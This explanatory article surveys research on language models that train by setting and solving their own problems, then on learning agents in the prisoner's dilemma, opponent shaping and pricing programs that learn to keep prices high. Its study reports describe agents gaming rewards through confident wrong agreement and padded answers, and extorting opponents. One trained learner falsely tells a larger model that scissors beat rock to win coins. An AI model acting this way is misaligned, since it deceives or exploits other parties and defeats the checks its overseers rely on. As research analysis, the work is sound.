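This formula gives the highest reward to a problem the solver gets right exactly once in eight attempts, which is harder than middling difficulty. But the proposer can't control the exact number of successes. If the solver's true chance of success is *p*, the proposer's average reward over eight attempts is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸. A problem with a 5 per cent chance of success usually goes unsolved, and its average reward is 0.29. The average reward is highest, at 0.65, when the chance of success is about 26 per cent.

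R-Zero's formula more directly favors problems of medium difficulty. If a fraction *a* of the solver's answers agree with the most common one, the proposer's reward is the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a*, which is highest when half the answers agree. The solver then trains only on problems with *a* between 0.3 and 0.7.

Both formulas make the proposer's environment non-stationary, because the reward for a given problem changes as the solver learns. In Absolute Zero, a problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75. Once the solver gets it right in seven of eight, the same problem earns 0.125, so the proposer has to find harder problems to keep its reward high.

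### Gains, mostly in the first round

The loop improves models. Zhao and colleagues trained two models, each with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), only on coding problems, and their average scores on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. On a combined measure of coding and mathematics, their system scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier systems trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen examples. Larger models gained more.

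Huang and colleagues reported a rise of 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters. According to the *R-Zero* project page, the general reasoning score rose from 27.1 to 34.3 after one round and 34.9 after two, then fell to 34.6 after three. A solver that trained on problems from an *untrained* proposer reached 30.8. About half the gain therefore did not require training the proposer, and nearly all the rest came in the first round. With the eight-billion-parameter version, the score was still rising slowly at the third round.

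### How the loop goes wrong

The proposer can drift towards trivial problems. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, point to Absolute Zero's tendency to produce programs that return their input unchanged. The reward formula is meant to discourage this by giving no reward for easy problems, but the proposer does not learn from that how to write good ones.

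The model that sets the problems can also drift towards problems nobody could solve. When a question leaves out a number it needs, the solver's answers will probably vary widely, and R-Zero treats this the same way as a hard question. Absolute Zero partly avoids this by building its problems from Python programs, since a program that runs has an output.

Another failure is loss of variety. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, reran R-Zero for five rounds and found that the proposer settled on a narrow set of question templates between the first round and the second. Measures of repeated wording barely changed, so a designer who relied on them would have missed the loss. R-Zero already had a penalty for repeated wording, but the proposer could avoid it by rewording the same question. By the last round, only 6.4 per cent of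 the larger proposer's problems were in the useful range of difficulty.

An outside model judged 465 of 510 problems in that range to be well posed, but found that the attached answers were right for only 163. Dineen and colleagues trained the solver on the proposer's stated answers rather than on majority answers. Majority answers also become less accurate as the problems get harder. VentureBeat reported that their accuracy in R-Zero fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third.

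Wrong majority answers are especially harmful because the solver's training makes them more common. If six attempts in ten give 12 and the correct answer is 15, training makes the solver more likely to answer 12, so the next vote is more lopsided. *CoVerRL* calls this the "consensus trap", in which the model grows more confident in its errors while its answers lose the variety that might have exposed them. A designer who can see only the rate of agreement will think the solver is improving.

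### A filter or a better reward?

Researchers have mostly treated these failures as faults in the reward and tried to correct it. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reward is the right place to intervene. They used Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver, and varied the reward and the *gate* independently. The gate is a filter that selects which problems enter training, and the reward determines how the model changes in response to them.

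Pu and colleagues used two kinds of problem. In the first, the solver predicts what a Python program will print. Python complicates the experiment because the model has already been trained on a lot of it and some programs print different things on different runs. So they repeated the experiment in a tiny invented language with fifteen operators and two whole-number variables, in which every valid problem has exactly one whole-number answer. For instance, MAX(x, SUB(y, x)) with x = 2 and y = 10 gives 8.

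For Python, the gate runs each program twice and accepts the problem only if both runs succeed and give the same output. With the gate off, the system accepts any response it can read as a problem.

The solver's reward had two versions. One gave 1 for matching the true output. The other gave each of sixteen attempts a reward equal to the fraction of the sixteen with the same answer, whether or not it was correct, so an answer that twelve attempts shared earned 0.75. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer gave. Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations. The untrained model scored about 0.14 on the Python test and 0.53 on the other test.

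| Gate | Proposer's reward relies on | Solver's reward relies on | Python score | Invented-language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
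| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every version learned when the gate was on, including one in which neither reward used the true output. When the gate was off, every version's performance collapsed to almost nothing, even with true outputs in both rewards. Performance also collapsed on separate tests of predicting inputs and writing code.

The ungated runs failed in two ways. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to make their attempts agree, and within about 200 steps their reward was close to its maximum and their accuracy close to zero. All sixteen attempts then earned the same reward, so the reward could no longer correct the solver. Solvers rewarded for the true output failed because the proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output changed from run to run, for example because it depended on the random order in which Python stores some data.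 Rewarding the true output was little use for these programs because an answer that was correct on one run could be wrong on the next.

In the invented language, which cannot produce ambiguous programs, the solvers with a truthful reward stayed near their starting score even without the gate. Pu and colleagues argue that the language itself served as the gate. That seems right, but then the claim that no reward was enough applies only to the setting where bad problems were possible. The invented-language gains are also small. The test had 150 problems, so a score of 0.60, reported as learning, is three problems higher than 0.58, reported as no change.

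### When a truthful proposer makes things worse

In the ungated Python runs that rewarded the solver for agreement, the solver reached confident, wrong agreement in fewer steps when the proposer had access to the truth than when the proposer marked its own work. One would expect the proposer with access to the truth to be safer, and Pu and colleagues call this result the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*.

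Their explanation is that a truthful proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, which make it easy for the solver's sixteen attempts to converge on one answer. The proposer's access to the truth improves the problems, which would help a solver rewarded for correct answers, but this solver is rewarded only for agreement among its attempts.

The evidence for this is thinner than for the gate. Both Python runs ended near zero, so they differed only in speed. In the invented language, the truthful proposer's partner finished well ahead, at 0.38 against 0.18. No experiment varied only how clean the problems were, and elsewhere the paper says that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems, which is hard to reconcile with this account. Even so, giving one learner better information doesn't necessarily help when the other's reward is unconnected to that information.

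### How much can the filter leak?

Pu and colleagues also let through a fraction of the bad problems in the version where neither reward relied on the truth. Letting through 5 per cent barely changed the Python test score, which was 0.668 instead of 0.674, but the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. The test score was still 0.651 at 20 per cent but fell to 0.004 at 40 per cent.

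On a broader test that mixed several kinds of problem, the solver scored 0.329 at a 40 per cent leak, slightly above its starting score of 0.313. The system would have looked stable to a team that tracked only this score, even though the solver had lost the skill it was training on.

Earlier theory for a fixed set of problems puts the tipping point where a filter does no better than chance, which here would be a leak of 100 per cent. Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse at a lower leak to feedback between the learners, since bad problems admitted in one round influence what the proposer writes in the next.

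Starting strict and relaxing later did not help. When Pu and colleagues introduced a 5 per cent leak after 150 steps, the score at step 500 was 0.481, against 0.686 for the run that stayed strict. Oddly, the same leak did almost no damage when it was present from the start. They don't explain the difference, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact thresholds.

### Running out of things to learn

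A strict gate stopped the collapse, but the solver's progress still levelled off. In the fully truthful gated run, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored problems until about step 440, then hardly at all. Late in the run with the strictest leak setting, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's outputs were entering the training pool.

Liu and colleagues argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contain more *learnable information* than the last round's. They define this using the shortest description of the data that a learner with limited computing power could produce. The description consists of a model of the patterns in the data and whatever the model fails to predict. The learnable information is the length of the model. A thousand programs that return their input need only a tiny model, which predicts them completely. A thousand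 random numbers also need only a tiny model, because there is no pattern to find. Problems that are too easy and problems that look like noise therefore both contain little learnable information.

Liu and colleagues argue that a proposer and solver that start from the same network can still teach each other something new, because some computations are much easier in one direction than in the other. For example, a proposer can multiply two large primes and ask the solver to recover them from the product. This adds no new facts to the system, but the solver has to work out something that the proposer got easily. The process can continue only while the problems stay within the solver's reach and keep requiring new methods.

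In their own small experiment, learnable information varied widely from round to round instead of rising. They propose three remedies: keeping the proposer and the checker in step with the solver, giving the model more capacity as it learns, and having it look for outside material. They acknowledge that the measure is new and that learnable information need not be useful for any particular task.

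This view fits the gated runs better than the collapses. Liu and colleagues' argument would not predict that a test as crude as running a program twice would make the difference between 0.67 and 0.007. But once the gate is in place, the proposer runs out of suitable new problems, and letting in bad ones doesn't make up for the shortage. Pu and colleagues themselves suggest adding outside problems from time to time.

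### Blocking words at random

Dineen and colleagues tried to keep the proposer from repeating itself without adding outside material. Their method, *vocabulary dropout*, blocks a random 15 or 25 per cent of the proposer's vocabulary and changes the selection with every batch of problems. A few symbols needed for formatting always stay available. If the proposer relies on questions about trains leaving stations, the word "train" will sometimes be blocked, and at other times "station". AlphaZero's designers added random noise to its moves for a similar reason.

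After five rounds of ordinary R-Zero, the eight-billion-parameter model averaged 39.4 on six mathematics tests, barely above the untrained model's 38.9. Blocking 25 per cent of the vocabulary raised the average to 43.8. The share of problems in the useful range of difficulty rose from 6.4 to 17.6 per cent, and the number of those with correct answers rose from 163 to 325.

About 70 per cent of that 4.4-point gain comes from two competition tests, and on one of them the ordinary R-Zero score has a standard error of 7.7 points. A second experiment is more persuasive. Dineen and colleagues took the final problems from each run, kept only those whose answers another model could confirm, and trained a fresh four-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on the vocabulary dropout problems scored 41.3, and the one trained on the ordinary R-Zero problems scored 38.2.

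The repair's effect depends on its settings. In the smaller model, blocking 15 per cent of words raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking 25 per cent lowered it to 36.5. The repair also made results worse when a large proposer trained with a small solver. It doesn't fix wrong answers either, since the proposer's accuracy fell to between 32 and 39 per cent by the last round with or without dropout.

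Other fixes bring back problems written by people. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, gives the proposer a bonus for posing problems in neglected areas of mathematics, using a map of 128 areas that Mishra built from about 12,500 existing problems. The bonus multiplies a reward for suitable difficulty, so an impossible question gets no reward, however unusual it is. This method beat R-Zero by 4.0 points on one competition test. The system in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer a few human examples and trains the solver on a mixture of human and generated problems. Mishra objects that this delays the plateau but biases the questions towards the topics people supplied.

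### What people still supply

"Zero data" in these papers means that nobody supplies a collection of training problems. But the models have already learned from human text, and researchers write the prompts, the reward formulas and the limits on difficulty. In Absolute Zero, they also supply Python, which defines exactly what counts as a correct answer. Pu and colleagues started their Python runs with 32 seed problems.

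One team therefore engineers the interaction by bringing the learners together and setting the terms on which they learn, but it does not design the problems themselves. Nobody asked for programs that return their input, or for sixteen matching wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, occasionally produced worrying reasoning during training, which they flagged as a reason for more work on safety.

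The gate is simple but has a large effect. In the Python experiment, somebody had to decide to admit only problems that gave the same output twice, instead of relying on the reward to discourage the others. A team can also use the gap between reward and accuracy to detect when bad problems are getting through the gate, since even a small leak widened the gap sharply while barely changing the test score. But a team can measure that gap only if it has an independent way to find the right answer.

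### Beyond short problems with one answer

Most real requests to a language model have no single right answer, so running a program twice doesn't help. In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried the loop on open-ended work such as research questions, planning and writing. Their proposer reads a Wikipedia article and sets a task based on it, and the solver has to search for the information it needs. A frozen copy of the original model writes a marking scheme from the article and grades the answers. It also rejects tasks that are too vague or unrelated to the article.

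With Qwen3-8B, the average score rose from 37.7 to 43.1 over three rounds. Without the gate, it fell to 37.4 by the third round, because the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the article. So a filter mattered here too, but this one also affected the proposer's reward, and the experiment doesn't show whether the filtering or the change in reward was responsible for the higher score.

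The gate was not enough on its own, however. The frozen judge tended to favor longer answers, so Kwan and colleagues had added a length penalty. When they removed the penalty and kept the gate, the solver wrote longer and longer answers, and the score fell to 32.8. This fault in the reward did more damage than removing the gate. The finding that a strict gate suffices under any reward does not extend to tasks where the judge can be fooled.

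In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained the judge along with the proposer and solver. The four-billion-parameter solver kept improving through ten rounds, while R-Zero and a related system peaked in the second. When they froze the judge, scores kept pace with those of the full system for three rounds and then levelled off.

To train the judge without human ratings, Chu and colleagues wrote two rules for deciding which of two answers is better. Under the first, the solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's, because only the solver has been trained to answer. Under the second, an answer assembled from smaller steps counts as better than one written in a single attempt. An outside model agreed with the second rule in 21 per cent of comparisons in the first round, but in 70 to 80 per cent later, once the solver was good enough for the smaller steps to help. The system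 improved throughout, so the rules did not have to be reliable from the start.

J-Zero requires problems to have the right format, penalises repetition and picks the problems on which the solver's scores vary most, but it has no strict check on whether a problem is valid. This counts against the idea that every loop needs a check like Pu and colleagues'. J-Zero still depends on selection rules that people wrote, and on a judge that began as a model already trained to score answers. Chu and colleagues did not test it without the selection rules.

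Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and similarly found that many kinds of self-training work where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and get worse where they can't. Their survey can't settle whether the same holds for the largest models. The proposer-solver experiments described here used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and, as Chen and colleagues point out, outsiders know only what the leading laboratories choose to publish about their own training loops.

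## Learners in the prisoner's dilemma: how cooperation is built in

The proposer and the solver had one owner, who wanted both to improve. Learners with different owners often have interests that conflict only in part, and each can then learn to do better for itself in a way that leaves both worse off. The standard model of this is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

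| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| First player defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting scores 0 instead of −1, and if the other player defects, it scores −2 instead of −3. Defecting is therefore better by 1 point in either case, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would score higher if they both cooperated.

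If the first player cooperates with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the first player's expected payoff is −2 − *p* + 2*q*. Its slope in *p* is −1 everywhere, so a gradient learner lowers *p* at every step until it reaches zero, and the other learner does the same with *q*. If both start at one half, each player's payoff falls from −1.5 to −2. The learners go straight to an equilibrium that is bad for both, instead of circling or spiraling as they did in matching pennies.

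### Playing more than once

Repeating the game lets each player respond to the other's earlier moves. With a *discount factor* of 0.96, a reward loses 4 per cent of its value for each round of delay, and the weights 1, 0.96, 0.96² and so on add up to 25. Suppose the other player uses *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Always cooperating earns −1 a round, for a discounted total of −25. Always defecting earns 0 in the first round and −2 in every later one, for a total of −48. Alternating, starting with a defection, gives a total of about −37. The best response to tit-for-tat is to keep cooperating, so two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, but two players that always defect are also in equilibrium.

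Simple learners, which follow their own gradient and treat the other's policy as fixed, often end up at mutual defection. Cooperating once lowers a learner's payoff by 1 now. If it makes the other player more likely to cooperate in the next round by an amount *d*, the learner gains 2 × 0.96 × *d*, which exceeds the loss only if *d* is above about 0.52. For tit-for-tat, *d* is 1. For an untrained learner whose probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection are picked at random, *d* exceeds 0.52 only about 11 per cent of the time. Most learners therefore start with partners against which defection gives a higher payoff, and they learn to defect. Each learner's defection also teaches the other to defect, but its gradient leaves out this effect.

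In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of simple learners averaged −1.98 a round. Learners can do better with other settings. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes pairs that cooperate a lot, a little or never, depending on their learning rate and discount factor.

### Putting the other's learning into the update

*Learning with opponent-learning awareness*, or LOLA, adds the missing effect to the learning rule. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the players' policies and V₁ and V₂ for their expected payoffs. A simple learner changes θ₁ by δ∇₁V₁, where δ is its step size and ∇₁V₁ is the slope of its payoff as θ₁ changes. A LOLA learner assumes that the other player is about to take a simple step of its own,

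Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

and tries to raise its payoff *after* that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For small steps this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because what the second player learns depends on how the first one behaves. Differentiating through that step, while ignoring any change in ∇₂V₁ itself, gives the LOLA update:

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The second term is new. Its factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much the first player gains when the second player's policy changes, and the factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the first player's behaviour changes the direction in which the second learns.

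In the one-shot game this term is zero, because the second player's slope is −1 whatever the first player does. The first player therefore cannot influence how the second learns, and a LOLA learner defects like any other learner.

In the repeated game, a player can influence what the other learns. For simplicity, suppose the second player cooperates with the same probability *q* in every round, while the first cooperates with probability *b* after a defection and *b* + *d* after cooperation. The second player's discounted average payoff rises with *q* at a rate of 1.92*d* − 1. The first player's falls with *d* at a rate of 0.96*q*, because a higher *d* means cooperating more often. A simple learner therefore reduces *d*. LOLA's extra term raises *d* by η × 1.92 × (2 − 0.96*d*), leaving out the common factor δ. With *q* and *d* both at one half, the two effects are −0.48 and 2.92η, so *d*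 grows if η is more than about 0.16. Once *d* passes 0.52, the second player starts learning to cooperate.

In the full experiments, each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 a round, and 81 per cent learned tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues also matched different kinds of learner against one another, including a second-order version that assumes its opponent uses LOLA.

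| Pairing | First player's average per round | Second player's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and simple | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and simple | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

If one owner switches their program from simple learning to LOLA, both owners gain, but the one who switched gains more. If the other owner then switches too, both gain again. Using second-order LOLA brings no advantage over a LOLA opponent.

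LOLA learners also converge in repeated matching pennies. They ended up playing heads and tails equally often in 98.8 per cent of cases, while simple learners with exact gradients never did. This is consistent with Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem about uncoupled rules, because LOLA uses the other player's payoffs and so is not uncoupled.

LOLA's main drawback is that it needs the other program's payoffs and parameters, which a firm rarely has for a rival's program. Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates the other player's policy from its actions. In their test game, two players collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but when it takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Simple learners took coins of either colour. LOLA learners took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time with full access, and about 60 per cent when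 they had to estimate.

LOLA also assumes that the other player is a simple learner, which is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) notes that each player then tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped, behaviour that earlier researchers had called "arrogant".

### When cooperating is a skill

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied games in which cooperating takes a whole policy rather than the single move it takes in these matrix games. To test whether a game is a *sequential social dilemma*, they sort trained policies into cooperative and defecting ones, play them against each other, and put the average rewards into a two-by-two table. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns at exploiting each other. Players must also have a reason to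 defect, which can be greed (exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it) or fear (being exploited is worse than mutual defection).

In the game Gathering, two players collect apples that reappear after a delay. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Hitting the rival earns nothing directly, but removing it leaves all the apples to the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and when one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The learners were simple, and each treated the other as part of the environment.

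The level of cooperation varied widely, although nobody changed the learning rule to promote it. Players in the gathering game became aggressive when apples were scarce and a hit removed the rival for a long time, and were more peaceful when apples were plentiful. Wolves hunted together more when the bonus for doing so was larger.

Hyperparameters also mattered. Players with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, even though both games can produce the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to which behaviour is harder to learn. Aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. A higher discount factor makes cooperation worthwhile against tit-for-tat, but it led to more defection in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because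 the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. A designer could therefore make learners more aggressive by giving them larger networks or a higher discount factor, without considering cooperation.

### Extortion comes first

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found a way to influence how another player learns without reading its parameters or differentiating through its updates. Their learning-aware player treats a series of matches as one long game, and the other player updates its policy between matches. The learning-aware player remembers the whole series and learns to maximise its own total reward, so influencing the other's learning becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

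Learners usually update on a batch of many parallel games. With a batch of 100, a single action moves the other player's update only about a hundredth as much as it would in a single game, so its effect on that player's learning is easy to lose. The method adds these small effects together instead of averaging them away. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives too much weight to the current match, and in this test its players ended up defecting.

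Meulemans and colleagues used the same prisoner's dilemma with 2 added to every payoff. Against simple learners, their players learned *extortion* rather than fair cooperation. An extorter makes cooperating its partner's best response while keeping most of the benefit. For example, with the original payoffs, it could cooperate 60 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and 5 per cent after its partner defects. After the first round, a partner that always cooperates gets −1.8 a round and one that always defects gets −1.9, so a simple learner drifts towards cooperating. When the partner always cooperates, the extorter gets −0.6 a round, more than the −1 from mutual cooperation.

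When two players that had learned extortion met, each one's policy rewarded the other for cooperating a little more, so training led both to cooperate. In groups that included both simple and learning-aware players, the learning-aware players came to cooperate with each other, but in groups of only learning-aware players, they kept defecting. Playing against simple learners gave the learning-aware players an incentive to switch from defection to extortion, and playing against each other gave them an incentive to switch from extortion to cooperation.

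This also explains why LOLA works and when it fails. LOLA simulates a simple learner that starts from the other player's actual policy. With few look-ahead steps, the simulated learner stays close to the real opponent, so the LOLA player gets both incentives. With many steps, the simulated learner moves too far from the real opponent, and only the incentive to extort remains. Two LOLA players that looked 20 steps ahead tried to extort each other and earned low rewards.

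### Varied partners instead of a model

Learners may not need a built-in model of each other's learning if playing a mixture of partners gives them the incentive to cooperate. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using networks that remember everything in the current 100-round game. Such a network can adapt to its opponent during a game without changing its parameters, which is called *in-context learning*. Training changes the parameters between games.

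Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against fixed opponents whose five cooperation probabilities were random, without being told which kind it faced. Learners trained this way came to cooperate with each other under two learning methods.

Weis and colleagues then took the process apart:

1. A network trained only on random fixed opponents learned to identify each one and settle on a best response within the game.
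2. They froze that network and trained a new learner against it. The new learner exploited its readiness to adapt and extorted it.
3. They trained two of these extorters against each other, and both moved to cooperation.

In the mixed population, every learner adapts within a game, which makes it open to extortion, and over many games it learns to extort others.

Cooperation disappeared when the researchers removed the fixed opponents, and also when they told each learner whom it was facing, including a fixed opponent's exact policy. A learner with that information does not have to adapt during the game, so another learner cannot extort it. Better information for the learners produced a worse result, as with the truthful proposer in the language-model experiments.

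The evidence is strongest for one of the two learning methods, which the researchers designed for this purpose and first trained on 200,000 games between random players. With the standard method, some pairs of extorters learned to cooperate but later went back to defecting, and the researchers tuned its hyperparameters separately for each experiment. So varied partners can replace a model of the other player's learning, but these results don't show that they do so reliably.

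In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open language models against themselves with ordinary reinforcement learning. The models were partly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma at first, but training removed this cooperation. The researchers then added a term adapted from earlier work on opponent shaping. If a player has recently done better than expected, the term reinforces its actions that help the other player. If it has done worse, the term reinforces its actions that hurt the other player. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players' average payoff per round was 2.96 with this term and 1.0 without it, which is the result of constant defection.

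Both versions also trained against saved earlier versions of the learner, so that kind of variety was not enough. Past versions of a greedy player may all be greedy, whereas the random opponents in Weis and colleagues' experiment included some that rewarded cooperation. Even with the extra term, two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model family broke down.

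### Shaping as exploitation

One objection to opponent shaping is that it works just as well for exploiting others. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both used simple learning, each earned 1.00 a round. The researchers then made one copy a shaper, which saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after its opponent had updated several times. The shaper earned 3.96 a round and its opponent 0.10. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating.

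The victim would have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, so its owner could have prevented the loss by watching its reward and stopping its training. Being shaped can sometimes help a learner. The simple learner earned −1.54 when paired with LOLA and −1.99 when paired with another simple learner.

The same algorithm also produced cooperation when Garcia Segura and colleagues changed only the shaper's reward, so that mutual cooperation scored highest. Every run reached mutual cooperation, and the opponent, whose payoffs were unchanged, earned 2.86. But rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperated and its opponent defected, so a generous reward does not guarantee a fair result.

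Designers can also train learners to resist exploitation. Piche and colleagues trained a learner against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, in a game about dividing coins. A round of rock-paper-scissors determined which player valued the coins more. The learner sometimes told the larger model that scissors beat rock, and the larger model, running with little reasoning, accepted this and gave up coins. A new learner found no such advantage against a frozen player trained with the reciprocity term, and it learned to cooperate.

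A single learned update rule can exploit a simple learner and also cooperate with another player that uses the same rule. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to serve as the update rule. After each match, it adjusts the player's policy using only that player's own experience and payoffs. By the end of 50 matches against this rule, a simple learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds, while the player using the rule cooperated in 16.4 per cent. When the researchers replayed the matches with that player's final policy fixed from the start, the simple learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. Its earlier cooperation therefore depended on how the other player's policy changed over time, not on the final policy alone. Two players that both used the rule cooperated in 99.8 per cent of their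 final rounds.

The designers' choice of objective contributed directly to that last result. The objective gave each player its own payoff, except when the rule trained against itself. Both players then received the average of their payoffs, so neither could gain at the other's expense by defecting. The rule's cooperation with copies is therefore weak evidence that self-interested learning leads to cooperation, though it is good evidence that a designer can get both behaviours from one rule.

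### Variety by design or by accident

The other objection is that training "without a built-in model" still leaves choices to designers. Weis and colleagues split their population equally between learners and fixed opponents, made the fixed opponents random, and hid the players' identities. Lee and colleagues gave 40 per cent of training to self-play, 40 per cent to play against simple learners, and 10 per cent each to players that almost always cooperate and players that almost always defect. Some teams now generate variety deliberately. *PopGen* (2026) creates partners with different styles for a cooperative cooking game, and adding a fourth partner to the population improved the trained player's performance with new partners by 34 per cent.

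The objection holds for these experiments. The designers brought the learners together, set the conditions under which they learned, and intended them to cooperate, although nobody programmed them to reciprocate. The designers chose the population of learners instead of writing a model of the opponent into the learning rule.

Useful variety could arise without a designer, because separate owners will often pick different learning rates for their own reasons. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) simulated populations of simple learners and pushed them away from cooperation at random, 500 times for each arrangement of learning rates. Populations with a single learning rate never fully recovered, while those with varied rates always did, because the slower learners kept responding to cooperation with cooperation while the others recovered. However, for some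 ratios of the benefit of cooperation to its cost, no amount of variation sustained cooperation.

An individual owner can't choose the mix of learners in an open market, and that mix can change. If Meulemans and colleagues' result carries over to such markets, a population could lose cooperation as owners replace simple learners with learning-aware ones, even if each replacement benefits the owner who makes it. Some simple pricing programs, however, reach jointly profitable prices without mechanisms of this kind.

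## Two pricing programs that learn to charge more

Two sellers face a repeated prisoner's dilemma when each can win customers by undercutting the other but both earn less in a price war. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two simple learning programs in this position. The programs learned to charge *supracompetitive prices*, which are prices above the one-shot Nash equilibrium price for competing sellers. They did so without instructions to cooperate, a way to communicate or a description of the market. The researchers also used none of the opponent models or mixed populations that produced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma experiments. Other researchers have reproduced the result, but they disagree about what keeps the prices high, and so about which design decisions produce them.

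### What each seller can earn

Each product costs 1 to make, and customers choose between the two products and buying nothing. A product with price *p* has weight *w* = e^(4(2 − *p*)), and buying nothing has weight 1. The first seller's share of customers and its profit are

*q*₁ = *w*₁/(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + 1) and π₁ = (*p*₁ − 1)*q*₁.

If both sellers charge 1.775, each weight is e^0.9, or 2.46. Each seller then gets 2.46/5.92 = 0.416 of the customers and earns 0.775 × 0.416 = 0.322.

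| Price that both sellers charge | Share of customers for each | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash price) | 0.471 | 0.223 |
| 1.775 | 0.416 | 0.322 |
| 1.925 (monopoly price) | 0.365 | 0.337 |

The monopoly price gives the sellers the highest joint profit. The *collusion index* measures how far an average price lies from the Nash price (0) towards the monopoly price (1). An average price of 1.775 is 0.302 above the Nash price, and the monopoly price is 0.452 above it, so the index is 0.302/0.452, or 0.67. At that price the sellers earn more than 85 per cent of the extra profit they would make by charging the monopoly price instead of the Nash price, because profit changes little near the monopoly price.

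The dilemma arises because each seller can earn more by undercutting the other. If one keeps its price at 1.775 and the other cuts to about 1.60, the one that cuts earns 0.353 and its rival earns 0.227.

### One step of Q-learning

Each program chooses among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and it sees the prices both programs charged in the previous period. Those two prices can form 15 × 15 = 225 combinations, so the program keeps a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates, one for each price it could charge after each combination. Each entry is an estimate of the total future profit, with a discount factor of 0.95 per period, from charging that price and then always choosing the price with the highest estimate.

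The method is called *Q-learning*. After each period, the program revises only the estimate for the situation it was in and the price it charged:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation).

Suppose both programs charged 1.78 last period. One program's estimates for this situation are 6.00 for charging 1.78 again and 6.02 for cutting to 1.58, so it cuts and earns 0.353. The last prices are now 1.58 and 1.78, and the program's best estimate for that situation is 5.70. It therefore moves its estimate for the cut 15% of the way towards 0.353 + 0.95 × 5.70 = 5.77, which gives 0.85 × 6.02 + 0.15 × 5.77 = 5.98. This is below 6.00, so the next time both prices are 1.78, the program will keep charging 1.78. The cut raised its immediate profit but led to a situation in which its best estimate was lower.

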